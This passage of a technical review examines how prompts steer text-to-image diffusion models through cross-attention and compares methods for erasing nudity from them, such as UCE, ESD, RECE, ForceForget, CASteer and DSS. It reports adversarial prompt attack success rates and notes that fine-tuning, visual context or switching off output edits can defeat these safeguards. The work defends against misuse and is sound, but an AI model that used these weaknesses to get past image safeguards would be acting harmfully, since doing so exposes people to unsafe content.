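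The experiment has two weaknesses. FID measures whether a set of pictures looks realistic, not whether each picture matches its prompt. The empty text also switches off guidance, because the two noise predictions that guidance compares become identical. The slightly better FID without late text may therefore come from the missing guidance.

In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) removed the text prompt, along with guidance, from the final steps of 50-step runs. They used CLIP scores to measure how well the images matched their prompts, which were 30,000 COCO captions.

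| Steps with text | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| First 40 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| First 30 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| First 20 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 19.6 |
| First 10 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| None | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first ten steps produced 80% of the text's total improvement to the image. In PixArt-Alpha, which has cross-attention layers but uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, they produced only 3%. The sampling rule matters too. With a different rule and 25 steps, PixArt-Alpha scored 29.4 with text in the first ten steps, close to its full score of 30.7, but only 20.6 with text in the first five. The text matters most early in the run in all these models, but how long that early period lasts has to be measured for each model and sampler.

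TGATE, a faster sampler by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, stores the cross-attention outputs at a chosen step and reuses them in all later steps. This lowered SDXL's score only slightly, from 74.92 to 72.41, on a benchmark that checks images against detailed prompts. But some details evidently still depend on fresh information from the text in later steps, and an unsafe detail could be one of them.

### What an attention map shows

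The weights that one token receives at all image positions form a grid, which researchers call its attention map. Hertz and colleagues found that, in a picture of a bear and a bird, the positions showing the bear gave high weights to "bear". The map depends on the image as well as the token, because the model computes each position's query from that position's current features. So a token's map can take the shape of a bear only once something like a bear has begun to form in the image.

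Yi and colleagues used cross-attention maps to find out when shapes appear. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 2,600 prompts, extracted the edges from each token's map at every step and compared them with the edges in the finished picture. The maps took on the picture's rough outline early. In one example, the outline was recognisable after 10 of 50 steps.

They explain the order through the noise. During training, the noisy latent is

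$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0 for heavy noise and close to 1 for light noise. Broad shapes correspond to low frequencies and fine textures to high ones. Images have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while random noise is equally strong at all of them. Suppose a shape has strength 10, a texture 0.5 and the noise 1. At $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t} = 0.3$, the shape still has strength 3 and the texture 0.15, against noise of 0.95. The network can then make out the shape but not the texture, so it settles the shape first when it removes the noise.

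An attention map shows where the network attends to a token, but not what the token contributes, because the map doesn't include the token's value. In an extreme case, Yi and colleagues found that the start-of-text marker received more than 90% of the weight on average, although the encoder's causal mask prevents it from containing any information about the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, all information from the prompt therefore enters through the remaining weight, which is less than 10% on average. A low weight on an unsafe word doesn't prove that little unsafe meaning is entering the image, especially when the end-of-text embeddings also carry that meaning.

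The division between "where" and "what" is not quite complete, though. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, trained small classifiers to identify a word from its attention map alone, choosing among ten animals or ten colours. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifiers were right 93% to 98% of the time for the five animals in the main results and 76% to 93% for the five colours. An outline could be enough to identify an animal but hardly helps with a colour, so the attention weights must also reflect something about the word besides the object's shape.

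In prompts such as "a green car", the map for "car" also revealed the colour in some cases, with accuracies between 16% and 80%, whereas the map for "a" revealed little. This is expected, because the causal mask lets a word's representation draw on earlier words but not later ones. Self-attention maps had much lower accuracies, at 36% to 59% for animals and 0% to 19% for colours. They seem to hold shape and layout rather than the object's identity.

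A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so Liu, Wang and colleagues also replaced maps during generation. When they tried to turn a dog into a rabbit while imposing the dog's cross-attention maps in every layer, the change was incomplete. The edit worked when they did not replace the maps. Hertz and colleagues had the same problem turning a bicycle into a car, and solved it by imposing the old maps only in the early steps. The weights therefore affect what appears as well as where, but the features that a token adds still come from its value.

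### Tracing a concept through the value matrices

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied this other half of the calculation. They write what one attention head adds to the image features as

$$\Delta z = A(z,c)\; c\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

Here $A$ holds the attention weights and $c$ is the text embedding. $W_V$ turns the text embedding into values, and $W_O$ turns the values into image features. Their product, $W_{OV}$, is the output-value (OV) circuit. The weights in $A$ change as the image forms, but $W_{OV}$ is the same at every step and for every prompt, so researchers can analyse it without generating any images.

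Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, gives

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a spectral component. It measures how much of the direction $u_i$ a text vector contains, multiplies that amount by $\sigma_i$ and adds the result to the image features in the direction $v_i$. To find the components for a concept, Bae and colleagues compare a prompt that contains the concept with a similar prompt that doesn't. They average each prompt's text vectors into one vector, $\bar c$, and give each component the score

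$$\Delta s_i = \sigma_i\big(\langle \bar c_{\text{concept}}, u_i\rangle - \langle \bar c_{\text{base}}, u_i\rangle\big)$$

They then rank the components of all heads together by the size of this score, select the top few per cent and change only those:

$$\widetilde W_{OV} = W_{OV} + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in S}\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

$S$ is the set of selected components in that head. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes them, $\alpha = 1$ leaves them unchanged, and $\alpha > 1$ strengthens the concept.

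Suppose a head has two components with strengths of 3 and 1. The ordinary prompt's average vector contains 0.2 of the first direction and 0.5 of the second, and the unsafe prompt's contains 0.6 and 0.7. Multiplying each strength by the difference between the prompts gives scores of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the first component should be removed. Ignoring attention weights, an end-of-text vector that contains 0.3 and 0.8 of the two directions would add 0.9 and 0.8 to the image features before the removal, and 0 and 0.8 after it. Every text position goes through the same matrix, so the removal also affects unsafe meaning that has spread to the end-of-text and padding embeddings.

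On Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15% to 20% of the components for nudity produced clothed figures or empty scenes. Removing more than 30% could damage the pictures overall. Bae and colleagues also tried keeping only the selected components. For Van Gogh's style, this produced brushwork patterns without a scene, and for neon light, glowing outlines. For nudity, it produced complete human figures, so this concept is apparently harder to separate from the rest of the picture. Related styles such as Van Gogh's and Monet's shared some components, so removing one concept can also weaken related ones.

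Bae and colleagues then used this method, spectral nullification, to remove the top 20% of the nudity components in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and compared the results with those of other methods on the same prompts. The table shows the ASR in per cent, measured with NudeNet. RECE, like UCE, edits the weights in closed form, and UnlearnDiffAtk is another set of adversarial prompts. K16 and K77 are two of the three versions of Ring-A-Bell in the comparison.

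| Method | Ring-A-Bell K16 | Ring-A-Bell K77 | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.89 | 87.37 | 25.03 | 68.10 | 69.76 | 50.70 |
| ESD | 76.84 | 74.74 | 13.04 | 24.80 | 50.24 | 26.06 |
| UCE | 22.11 | 21.05 | 8.06 | 41.00 | 38.05 | 21.13 |
| RECE | 10.53 | 7.37 | 4.24 | 25.00 | 21.46 | 9.15 |
| SAFREE | 65.26 | 45.26 | 6.26 | 29.90 | 38.54 | 14.79 |
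| SLD-Strong | 18.95 | 6.32 | 2.33 | 7.70 | 11.71 | 7.04 |
| Spectral nullification | 41.05 | 30.53 | 4.24 | 17.60 | 18.54 | 8.45 |

Spectral nullification beat ESD and SAFREE on every set, but SLD-Strong, a setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, had a lower attack success rate on all of them. RECE did far better than spectral nullification on Ring-A-Bell and somewhat worse on MMA-Diffusion, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. Bae and colleagues describe their method's performance as comparable to that of existing methods, which is fair for the mid-ranked methods in the table but not for the best one.

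The results are more valuable as evidence about the mechanism. Removing the selected components lowered the ASR on all the sets, so they carry much of what the network needs to draw nudity from a prompt. The comparison doesn't include a control that removes the same number of components at random, which would show how specific the effect is. About 42% of the successful Ring-A-Bell K16 prompts still worked after the removal. They may express nudity through text directions that the ordinary prompts used for the selection didn't reveal.

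### Is cross-attention a channel?

Calling cross-attention a channel implies that the prompt's meaning passes through it and that changing what passes through changes the picture. The architecture of a typical U-Net model nearly settles the first claim. *Finding NeMo* (2024) points out that the noise predictor in most text-to-image models receives guidance only through the cross-attention layers. For the second claim, attention maps, classifiers and the measured convergence offer only correlations, but interventions that replaced the embedding, imposed other maps or removed components support it. Only the work by Bae and colleagues tested this claim with unsafe prompts, while the timing experiments used everyday ones.

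The word "channel" describes how the prompt's meaning enters the image better than how that meaning develops afterwards. Once the latent contains a recognisable figure, the network can continue developing it without the text, because the noise prediction depends on the latent and the network has learned in training what such figures look like. Self-attention then passes information between the parts of the figure. The prompt's early influence can therefore determine the final image even when cross-attention contributes nothing important in later steps.

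Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested self-attention by reusing its old outputs for several steps instead of computing new ones. In a 20-step run of PixArt-Alpha, this worsened the FID from 10.11 to 11.48 when done in the first half and to 17.00 when done in the second. So self-attention matters more in the second half, when cross-attention matters less. However, the test measured image quality and didn't trace any particular content from the text to the image.

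*Diffusion in Diffusion* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows how image regions affect one another. The researchers turned a plain grey picture and a plain white one back into noisy latents, joined half of each and let the model denoise the result. The colours blended strongly when they joined the halves at a noisy stage and stayed separate when they joined them near the end of denoising, so content that enters early has more opportunity to spread.

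A test in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) more directly separates a concept's entry into the image from its later development. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and a model that has undergone concept erasure runs the rest. If the concept appears, the erased model can still develop it from a partly formed image, even if it can no longer start it from text. Some erasure methods, including RECE, had seemed to remove nearly all traces of a concept when tested with adversarial prompts, but the results were less clear-cut in this test and others that supply visual context.

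Some attacks recover erased concepts without any text. *VisualErase* (2026) concludes from them that erasure has to remove the visual route to a concept as well as its textual triggers. Blocking cross-attention protects against prompts for a concept, but it doesn't remove the network's ability to draw that concept.

### When a safeguard has to act

A safeguard that works by changing the text's influence has to act while the text still strongly affects the image. In the Stable Diffusion models above, cleaning the text embedding after step 20 of 50 would be too late to prevent most of the content described in the prompt. A later safeguard has to change the latent or the image features. Models that need very few steps leave even less time. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues froze the cross-attention outputs of a four-step version of SDXL after the first step, the FID stayed at about 25.0.

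Tests of SAFREE's components on Stable Diffusion 1.4 provide indirect evidence that the same timing holds for unsafe prompts. Using the filtered embedding for only a few steps worked almost as well as using it throughout. Those steps were probably the first ones, since early steps can determine how the rest of the image develops. If so, the unsafe embedding had little effect afterward, even though it was used for most of the run.

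Acting as early as possible isn't always best, as Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, discovered. A negative prompt names something the picture should not contain, and the sampler subtracts the corresponding noise prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, p_+) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, p_-)$$

Here $p_+$ is the user's prompt and $p_-$ is the negative prompt. The subtraction can cancel an object only if both predictions place it in the same part of the image. In 30-step runs of Stable Diffusion 2, negative nouns had their strongest effect around step 5 and negative adjectives around step 10. In one failed case, the negative prompt's attention did not reach the right place until step 8, when the object was almost fully formed and only small details could still change.

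Applying the negative prompt too early could produce the object it named. When "glasses" was the negative prompt in only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that had none without the negative prompt. Ban and colleagues suggest that subtracting an object's pattern from a plain background leaves a pattern of the same shape, which the network then develops into the object. They also found that noise predictions tend to keep the same direction from step to step, so an early mistake can persist.

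The timing measurements cover only ten pairs of prompts with ten random seeds each, all on harmless subjects, so the exact steps may not apply to unsafe content. The risk is relevant to safeguards such as Safe Latent Diffusion, which also push the noise prediction away from a concept. They are evidently still useful, since SLD-Strong had the lowest ASR on most of the sets that Bae and colleagues used. But the best time to subtract a concept may be a few steps into the run, when there is something to cancel and the picture can still change.

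## Can cross-attention be changed so that it stops carrying an unsafe concept?

A developer can change cross-attention in two ways. A weight edit alters the learned matrices before anyone uses the model, so that an unsafe phrase no longer produces unsafe features. An output edit corrects the vectors that the layers produce while the model generates an image, and leaves the matrices unchanged. UCE, ESD and ForceForget are weight edits, and CASteer and DSS are output edits.

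### Rewriting the key and value matrices

Keys and values depend only on the text embedding, so a developer can change how the network reads a phrase without generating any images. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced UCE for this purpose. The developer lists the phrases to erase, a harmless replacement for each, and other phrases to preserve. For every key and value matrix, UCE finds the new matrix $W$ that minimises

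$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\|_2^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the embedding of a phrase to erase and $c_j$ that of a phrase to preserve. The target $v_i^* = W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*$ is what the old matrix produced for the replacement $c_i^*$, as *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains. The first sum makes the network treat the unsafe phrase like its replacement, and the second keeps its response to the preserved phrases the same. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

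$$W = \Big(\sum_{i} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{j} W_{\text{old}}\,c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed phrases together cover every direction of the embedding space. According to *Empty SPACE* (2026), UCE therefore has a third term that guarantees that the inverse exists and also helps preserve other concepts.

Suppose text vectors have three numbers and the old value matrix copies them unchanged. The unsafe phrase is (1, 0, 0), and its replacement, which is also the phrase to preserve, is (0, 1, 0). If the third term has a very small weight, the new matrix turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0) and leaves the other two directions alone. An end-of-text vector of (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) then becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the edit removes the unsafe direction even from a vector that was not on the list. But if the third number also expresses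 nudity in a way that the listed phrase doesn't, the edit leaves that part unchanged.

Such gaps would explain why Chen and colleagues' similar edit worked so much better when they fitted it to many end-of-text embeddings instead of keywords. RECE is designed to find the gaps automatically. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes RECE as alternating between making a closed-form edit and calculating an adversarial embedding, which becomes the next target.

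### Training the network to avoid a concept

Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trained the network instead of solving an equation. Their method, ESD, needs only the name of the concept and a frozen copy of the original model. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out the training target, which in the notation used here is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big]$$

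where $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen weights and $\eta$ for the strength. The bracket is the same difference that guidance multiplies, and ESD trains the model to make the opposite one.

Suppose again that the original network predicts 0.15 without a prompt and 0.20 with the concept. At $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.10. If training reaches this target and leaves the prediction without a prompt unchanged, guidance at $s = 10$ amplifies the shift away from the concept, giving 0.15 + 10 × (0.10 − 0.15) = −0.35. The original model would give 0.65.

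ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and is meant for content that a prompt names, such as an artist's style. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports training for 1,000 iterations to erase a style, using the artist's name as the prompt. ESD-u trains the other layers and is meant for concepts such as nudity, which should disappear whatever the prompt.

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) compares ESD-x and ESD-u on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. In pictures generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts for the original model, 312 after ESD-x and 121 after ESD-u. Training the layers outside cross-attention, as ESD-u does, therefore removed much more nudity. However, UCE and RECE also did better than ESD-x, leaving 182 and 66 detections, and both change only cross-attention matrices. The weak point therefore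 seems to be ESD-x's training rather than its choice of cross-attention, at least for this concept.

### Training with a reward

UCE and ESD both need an explicit target for the unsafe phrase. Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, used reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished picture. The model makes a picture from one of four general words for nudity or sexual content. A classifier then rates how neutral ($\varpi_s$) and how pornographic ($\varpi_u$) the picture is, and the safety reward is

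$$r_{\text{safe}} = \varpi_s - 2\,\varpi_u$$

Ratings of 0.1 and 0.8, for example, give a reward of −1.5, while 0.9 and 0.05 give 0.8. On its own, this reward would favour any safe picture, including one unrelated to the prompt. Han and Li therefore add an alignment reward. A captioning model describes the picture, a filter deletes sexual words from the caption, and CLIP measures how well the picture matches the remaining text. CLIP also compares the picture with a fixed description of a clothed person. Training rescales the two rewards, adds them and adjusts the weights to make pictures with high rewards more likely.

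Some of the adjustable weights are in LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen cross-attention projections. The rest are in a separate "safe adapter" that computes the keys and values for the last four positions of the text embedding, which contain only padding unless the prompt is very long. Han and Li intend the adapter to draw attention away from unsafe tokens. If its keys match the image features strongly, those four positions receive more attention and the others receive less, and the adapter's values can then add safe content.

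On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ForceForget reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P from 810 to 38. The share of pictures with no detectable nudity was 100% on the Ring-A-Bell prompts (95.44% for RECE), 100% on MMA-Diffusion (73.10% for RECE) and 99.63% on P4D (86.03% for RECE). The reward used a classifier other than NudeNet, so training did not directly optimise the test score. However, image quality suffered, with FID rising from 19.59 to 26.73, compared with 22.12 for RECE. The CLIP score also fell from 31.33 to 30.53.

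Han and Li also gave the model a starting picture along with a prompt that asked for a naked person. When the starting pictures showed nude people, 96.4% of ForceForget's results had no detectable nudity, compared with 28.6% for RECE and 12.4% for ESD. A trained change to cross-attention can evidently push an existing figure towards clothing, as well as withhold a concept. But the prompt named nudity, which gave the altered layers something to react to, so the same pictures with a harmless prompt would be a harder test.

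### Does a weight edit survive harmless fine-tuning?

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that ESD's protection holds even if a user has access to the model's weights. Alam and colleagues tested how well weight edits survive something much milder than a deliberate attack. Companies and hobbyists routinely train image models further on harmless pictures to teach them a style or a subject, and SPQR, their benchmark, measures how unsafe the model is before and after such training. It scores robustness as

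$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta_h}}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the harmfulness after fine-tuning minus the harmfulness before it. The table shows the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, after three kinds of fine-tuning on captioned everyday photographs. MACE combines LoRA adapters for separate concepts with a closed-form edit.

| Method | All weights | Cross-attention only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
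| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |

The scores are useful for ranking the methods but don't measure how many unsafe images came back. The formula gives a score of 0.5 to a model whose safety doesn't change. A method called SalUn scored 1.000 after LoRA training, which would require harmfulness to fall by more than seven points on a 100-point scale. But SalUn's safety score implies that its harmfulness was only 0.2 points before the fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues must have scaled the numbers in a way the formula doesn't show.

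RECE held up best both when fine-tuning changed all weights and when it changed only cross-attention. UCE, the other closed-form edit, came second when all weights changed but fell behind SalUn (0.869) when only cross-attention did. AdvUnlearn did badly in every column. The benchmark can't show which layers matter most, because the three kinds of fine-tuning also differed in length. LoRA ran for one to three epochs, while fine-tuning all weights ran for 10 to 20. Alam and colleagues suggest explanations for the success of RECE, MACE and UCE but did not test them.

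The fine-tuning data made a large difference. After full fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, the average score was 0.571 for UCE and 0.291 for ESD. Harder test prompts also exposed more damage. When Alam and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell prompts to test the models fine-tuned on ordinary photographs, UCE scored 0.384 and ESD 0.020, while RECE still scored 0.727.

A developer could easily miss the loss of safety, because the usual quality measures improved. After fine-tuning, the FID fell by 11.3 for UCE and 4.9 for ESD, and the CLIP score rose slightly for both. Anyone who fine-tunes a model whose weights have been edited therefore has to repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the new training images are harmless.

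### Steering the outputs

CASteer, a method from Gaintseva and colleagues, requires no training. It measures how a concept changes the outputs of cross-attention, then subtracts that change during generation.

The preparation starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "A picture of a man" with and without "baroque style". For nudity, Gaintseva and colleagues combined 15 descriptions of people with 14 settings to get 210 pairs. The model generates a picture from each prompt, with the same random seed within a pair, and the program saves the output of every cross-attention layer $i$ at every denoising step $t$. It averages these outputs over all image patches (the positions in the latent's grid) and over all pairs. This gives one mean vector with the concept, $\bar h_{it}^{+}$, and one without it, $\bar h_{it}^{-}$. The steering vector is the difference between them,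 scaled to length 1:

$$v_{it} = \frac{\bar h_{it}^{+} - \bar h_{it}^{-}}{\|\bar h_{it}^{+} - \bar h_{it}^{-}\|_2}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the squared length, but its later steps require vectors of length 1. Averaging over patches removes information about where the concept appeared, so the same vector applies to every part of the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, so a 50-step run needs 800 steering vectors.

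During generation, CASteer corrects the output $h$ at each image patch:

$$h' = h - \beta\,\langle h, v\rangle\, v$$

The dot product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how much of the concept the output contains, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Take $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, so that the first number represents the concept and the dot product is 3. At strength 1, the result is (0, 4), which contains none of the concept. At strength 2, it is (−3, 4). The concept now has the opposite sign, but the second number and the vector's length of 5 are unchanged. Gaintseva and colleagues chose strength 2 for this reason.

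Strength 2 has a drawback for patches that already point away from the concept. The output (−3, 4) has a dot product of −3, so the formula would turn it into (3, 4) and add the concept. Clipping prevents this by replacing negative dot products with zero:

$$h' = h - \max\big(\beta\,\langle h, v\rangle,\ 0\big)\, v$$

With clipping, (−3, 4) stays as it is, while (3, 4) still becomes (−3, 4).

The correction needs to be scaled by the dot product. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to erase the cartoon dog Snoopy by subtracting the same amount everywhere instead. Their CLIP-based measure of Snoopy's presence fell only from 78.5 to 76.3 when they subtracted the vector once, and to 72.7 when they subtracted it twice. The scaled correction reduced it to 45.8. In a test with nudity vectors, subtracting a constant amount twice also raised the FID on everyday captions from 14.04 to 55.34.

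### How well steering works

The table compares CASteer with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by the number of NudeNet detections in images generated from all 4,703 I2P prompts and by image quality on 30,000 COCO captions. The detection total includes feet, bellies and armpits, which make up more than half of the original model's detections, so the table also gives the sum for chests, genitals and buttocks alone.

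| Method | All detections | Chests, genitals, buttocks | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 304 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| ESD-x | 312 | 145 | 30.69 | 14.41 |
| UCE | 182 | 62 | 30.85 | 14.07 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 33 | 30.21 | 15.10 |
| RECE | 66 | 18 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | 28.14 | 17.18 |
| CASteer, no clipping | 12 | 9 | 30.69 | 13.28 |
| CASteer, clipping | 7 | 7 | 31.09 | 13.02 |

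CASteer with clipping had the fewest detections overall, a fall of almost 99%. AdvUnlearn did better on the narrower count, but its pictures matched harmless prompts less well and had a worse FID. CASteer removed nearly as much nudity by that count, with almost no loss of quality by these measures. Its FID was slightly lower than the original model's, but the difference is too small to indicate much about how the pictures look.

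ForceForget's 38 detections can't be compared directly with CASteer's 7, because the two laboratories counted different numbers for the same undefended model. On the narrower count, ForceForget reduced detections from 435 to 10 and CASteer from 304 to 7, leaving about 2.3% in both cases. Han and Li also tested adversarial prompts. Gaintseva and colleagues call the I2P prompts adversarial, but those prompts come from real users, so the results don't establish how well CASteer resists prompts optimised to get around a safeguard.

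CASteer did less well when it had to suppress all seven I2P categories at once. The share of pictures that the Q16 classifier flagged as inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 25.58% with clipping and 28.94% without it. Sexual content fell the most, from 60.2% to 20.73%, while hate fell only from 44.2% to 29.0%. Receler, a training-based method, reached 27.0% overall, and UCE reached 31.3%. Because Q16 is unreliable, small differences between methods mean little here, but about half of the flagged pictures remained.

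This may be partly because CASteer used a single vector for this task, the average of the vectors for the separate categories. If the seven directions were at right angles, removing their average would remove only a seventh of each concept, or two sevenths at strength 2. Real directions probably overlap, which would make the effect larger. Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can work poorly for unrelated concepts, and instead propose making the vectors perpendicular and applying them one after another. When they erased Snoopy and nudity this way, 14 or 15 nudity detections remained, not many more than when they erased nudity alone.

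Steering also changes pictures of other subjects. With Snoopy erased, pictures of Mickey Mouse had an FID of 89.6 relative to the original model's pictures, and pictures of legislators had an FID of 37.1. DoCo, a training-based method, removed Snoopy about as well and changed the same subjects far less, with FIDs of 31.1 and 5.6. But DoCo did badly on nudity, with 906 detections on I2P, and often failed when a prompt described a character without naming it. CASteer was more consistent on those prompts, as expected of a method that detects the concept in the layer's output instead of the wording. Tan and colleagues, who found that some weight edits increased the number of unsafe images, use CASteer as the second stage of DTVI.

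### Why steer this part of the network?

When Gaintseva and colleagues applied the same steering to the outputs of self-attention or of the network's other layers, it completely ruined the pictures. They also compared three places within cross-attention for erasing Snoopy at strength 2. The second column shows how much of Snoopy remained, and the third shows how much pictures of Mickey Mouse changed.

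| Place of steering | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for Mickey Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | – |
| Keys and values | 62.79 | 43.5 |
| Outputs of individual attention heads | 48.94 | 67.3 |
| Output of the whole layer | 48.7 | 68.5 |

The paper attributes these numbers to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but elsewhere it gives the same baseline of 74.3 for SDXL, so they probably come from SDXL. Steering the keys and values removed less of Snoopy but also did less damage to Mickey Mouse. It might have matched the others on both measures at a higher strength, but the comparison doesn't include a higher setting. Steering individual heads worked about as well as steering whole layers, and AEGIS later used single heads.

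Steering any single layer had a negligible effect. Steering only the last 36 layers of SDXL removed Van Gogh's style but left more of Snoopy than steering every layer did (57.2 compared with 48.7). This suggests that style depends mostly on late layers, while an object's shape enters through many layers. All these comparisons used harmless subjects, so it is unknown whether nudity or violence would show the same pattern.

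Gaintseva and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for steering outputs instead of the text embedding. For small changes, the outputs $h$ of all cross-attention layers depend on the text embedding $e$ approximately as

$$h \approx h_0 + G\,(e - e_0)$$

where the matrix $G$ describes how the outputs respond to the embedding. Every small change to the embedding produces some change in the outputs, so anyone who can alter the outputs directly can reproduce it. The reverse holds only if $G$ can produce every possible change in the outputs. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text embedding has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, while a single cross-attention layer at the finest resolution has more than 1.3 million output numbers. Most changes to the outputs are therefore out of reach for a text-side intervention.

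The best possible output edit is therefore at least as good as the best possible embedding edit. Only experiments can show whether a steering vector comes close to the best edit.

### Folding the correction into the weights

Without clipping, CASteer's correction is a multiplication by a fixed matrix, so a developer can build it into the model. In SDXL and SANA, a newer model based on a transformer, each cross-attention block ends by multiplying its result $u$ by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Steering then gives

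$$h' = (I - \beta\,v v^\top)\,W_{\text{out}}\,u = W'_{\text{out}}\,u$$

and the developer can store $W'_{\text{out}}$ in place of $W_{\text{out}}$. With $v = (1, 0)$ and strength 2, this only changes the sign of the matrix's first row. The edited model runs as fast as the original. Clipping rules this out, because the correction then depends on the sign of each patch's dot product, and no fixed matrix can do that.

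A stored matrix is also the same at every denoising step, so each layer can have only one steering vector. For SDXL and SANA, Gaintseva and colleagues took the vectors from versions that generate an image in a single step. The unclipped correction reduced nudity detections in SDXL from 282 to 27, compared with 26 with clipping. In SANA, it reduced them from 91 to 9, compared with 2 with clipping. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, vectors from the first step alone left 27 detections without clipping, compared with 7 for the full method.

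Once folded in, CASteer is a weight edit like UCE. UCE changes how the network processes selected text vectors, so it may miss unusual phrasings. CASteer instead reverses one direction in the layer's output, whichever text vector the concept came from, but it can miss content that the layer represents in another direction. In SDXL, strength 1 removes the steering direction exactly, yet it left 86 of the 282 detections. One average direction per layer evidently doesn't capture everything the network uses to generate nudity, and reversing that direction at strength 2 seems to compensate for some of what it misses.

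### Steering towards a safe reference

CASteer moves features away from a concept without specifying what should replace it. *Dynamic Eraser for Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Gong, 2026) introduces DSS, which moves features towards a harmless alternative. To find candidates, DSS locates the region of the embedding space where unsafe examples are densest, moves outward to its edge and picks the closest matches from a pool of harmless descriptions.

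During generation, DSS averages the features at the first cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net. It compares the result with an unsafe centre $C_S$, the mean for unsafe prompts, and with a safe centre $C_N$, a weighted average of the harmless candidates that favours those most similar to the current features. If the relative similarity to $C_S$ exceeds a threshold, DSS corrects the text embedding and the features in the middle and later cross-attention layers. It moves the features $f$ along the line from the unsafe to the safe centre:

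$$f' = f + a\,(C_N - C_S)$$

The amount $a$ should bring $f'$ close to the safe centre without changing $f$ more than necessary. DSS therefore minimises $\|f' - C_N\|^2 + \lambda\|f' - f\|^2$, and the solution is

$$a = \frac{(f - C_N)^\top (C_S - C_N)}{(1+\lambda)\,\|C_S - C_N\|^2}$$

For $f = (3, 4)$ again, with an unsafe centre of (4, 0) and a safe centre of (1, 0), $a$ is 6/9 at $\lambda = 0$, and the features become (1, 4). The first number equals that of the safe centre, and the second is unchanged. At $\lambda = 1$, the move is half as long and gives (2, 4). If the safe centre were (0, 0), DSS at $\lambda = 0$ would give (0, 4), the same as CASteer at strength 1. Unlike CASteer, DSS moves the features toward the level of the concept found in similar harmless pictures, which need not be zero.

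Gong reports that on Stable Diffusion 1.4, DSS erased 99.4% of painting styles and 97.3% of objects, but only 85.1% of unsafe content. The average over nine concepts was 91.0%, compared with 85.9% for the best other method. DSS also depends on its detector, because it doesn't correct prompts that score below a threshold. Gong sets the threshold halfway between the highest score of any harmless sample prompt and the lowest score of any unsafe one, so a single unusual prompt in the sample can shift it.

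### Who can undo the change?

An output edit is extra code that runs during generation, and whoever runs an open model can switch it off. A weight edit is part of the file that users download, so removing it takes further training or a copy of the original weights. A weight edit therefore helps only if the developer never publishes the unedited model. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is already public, so people can still use it whatever edits are made later.

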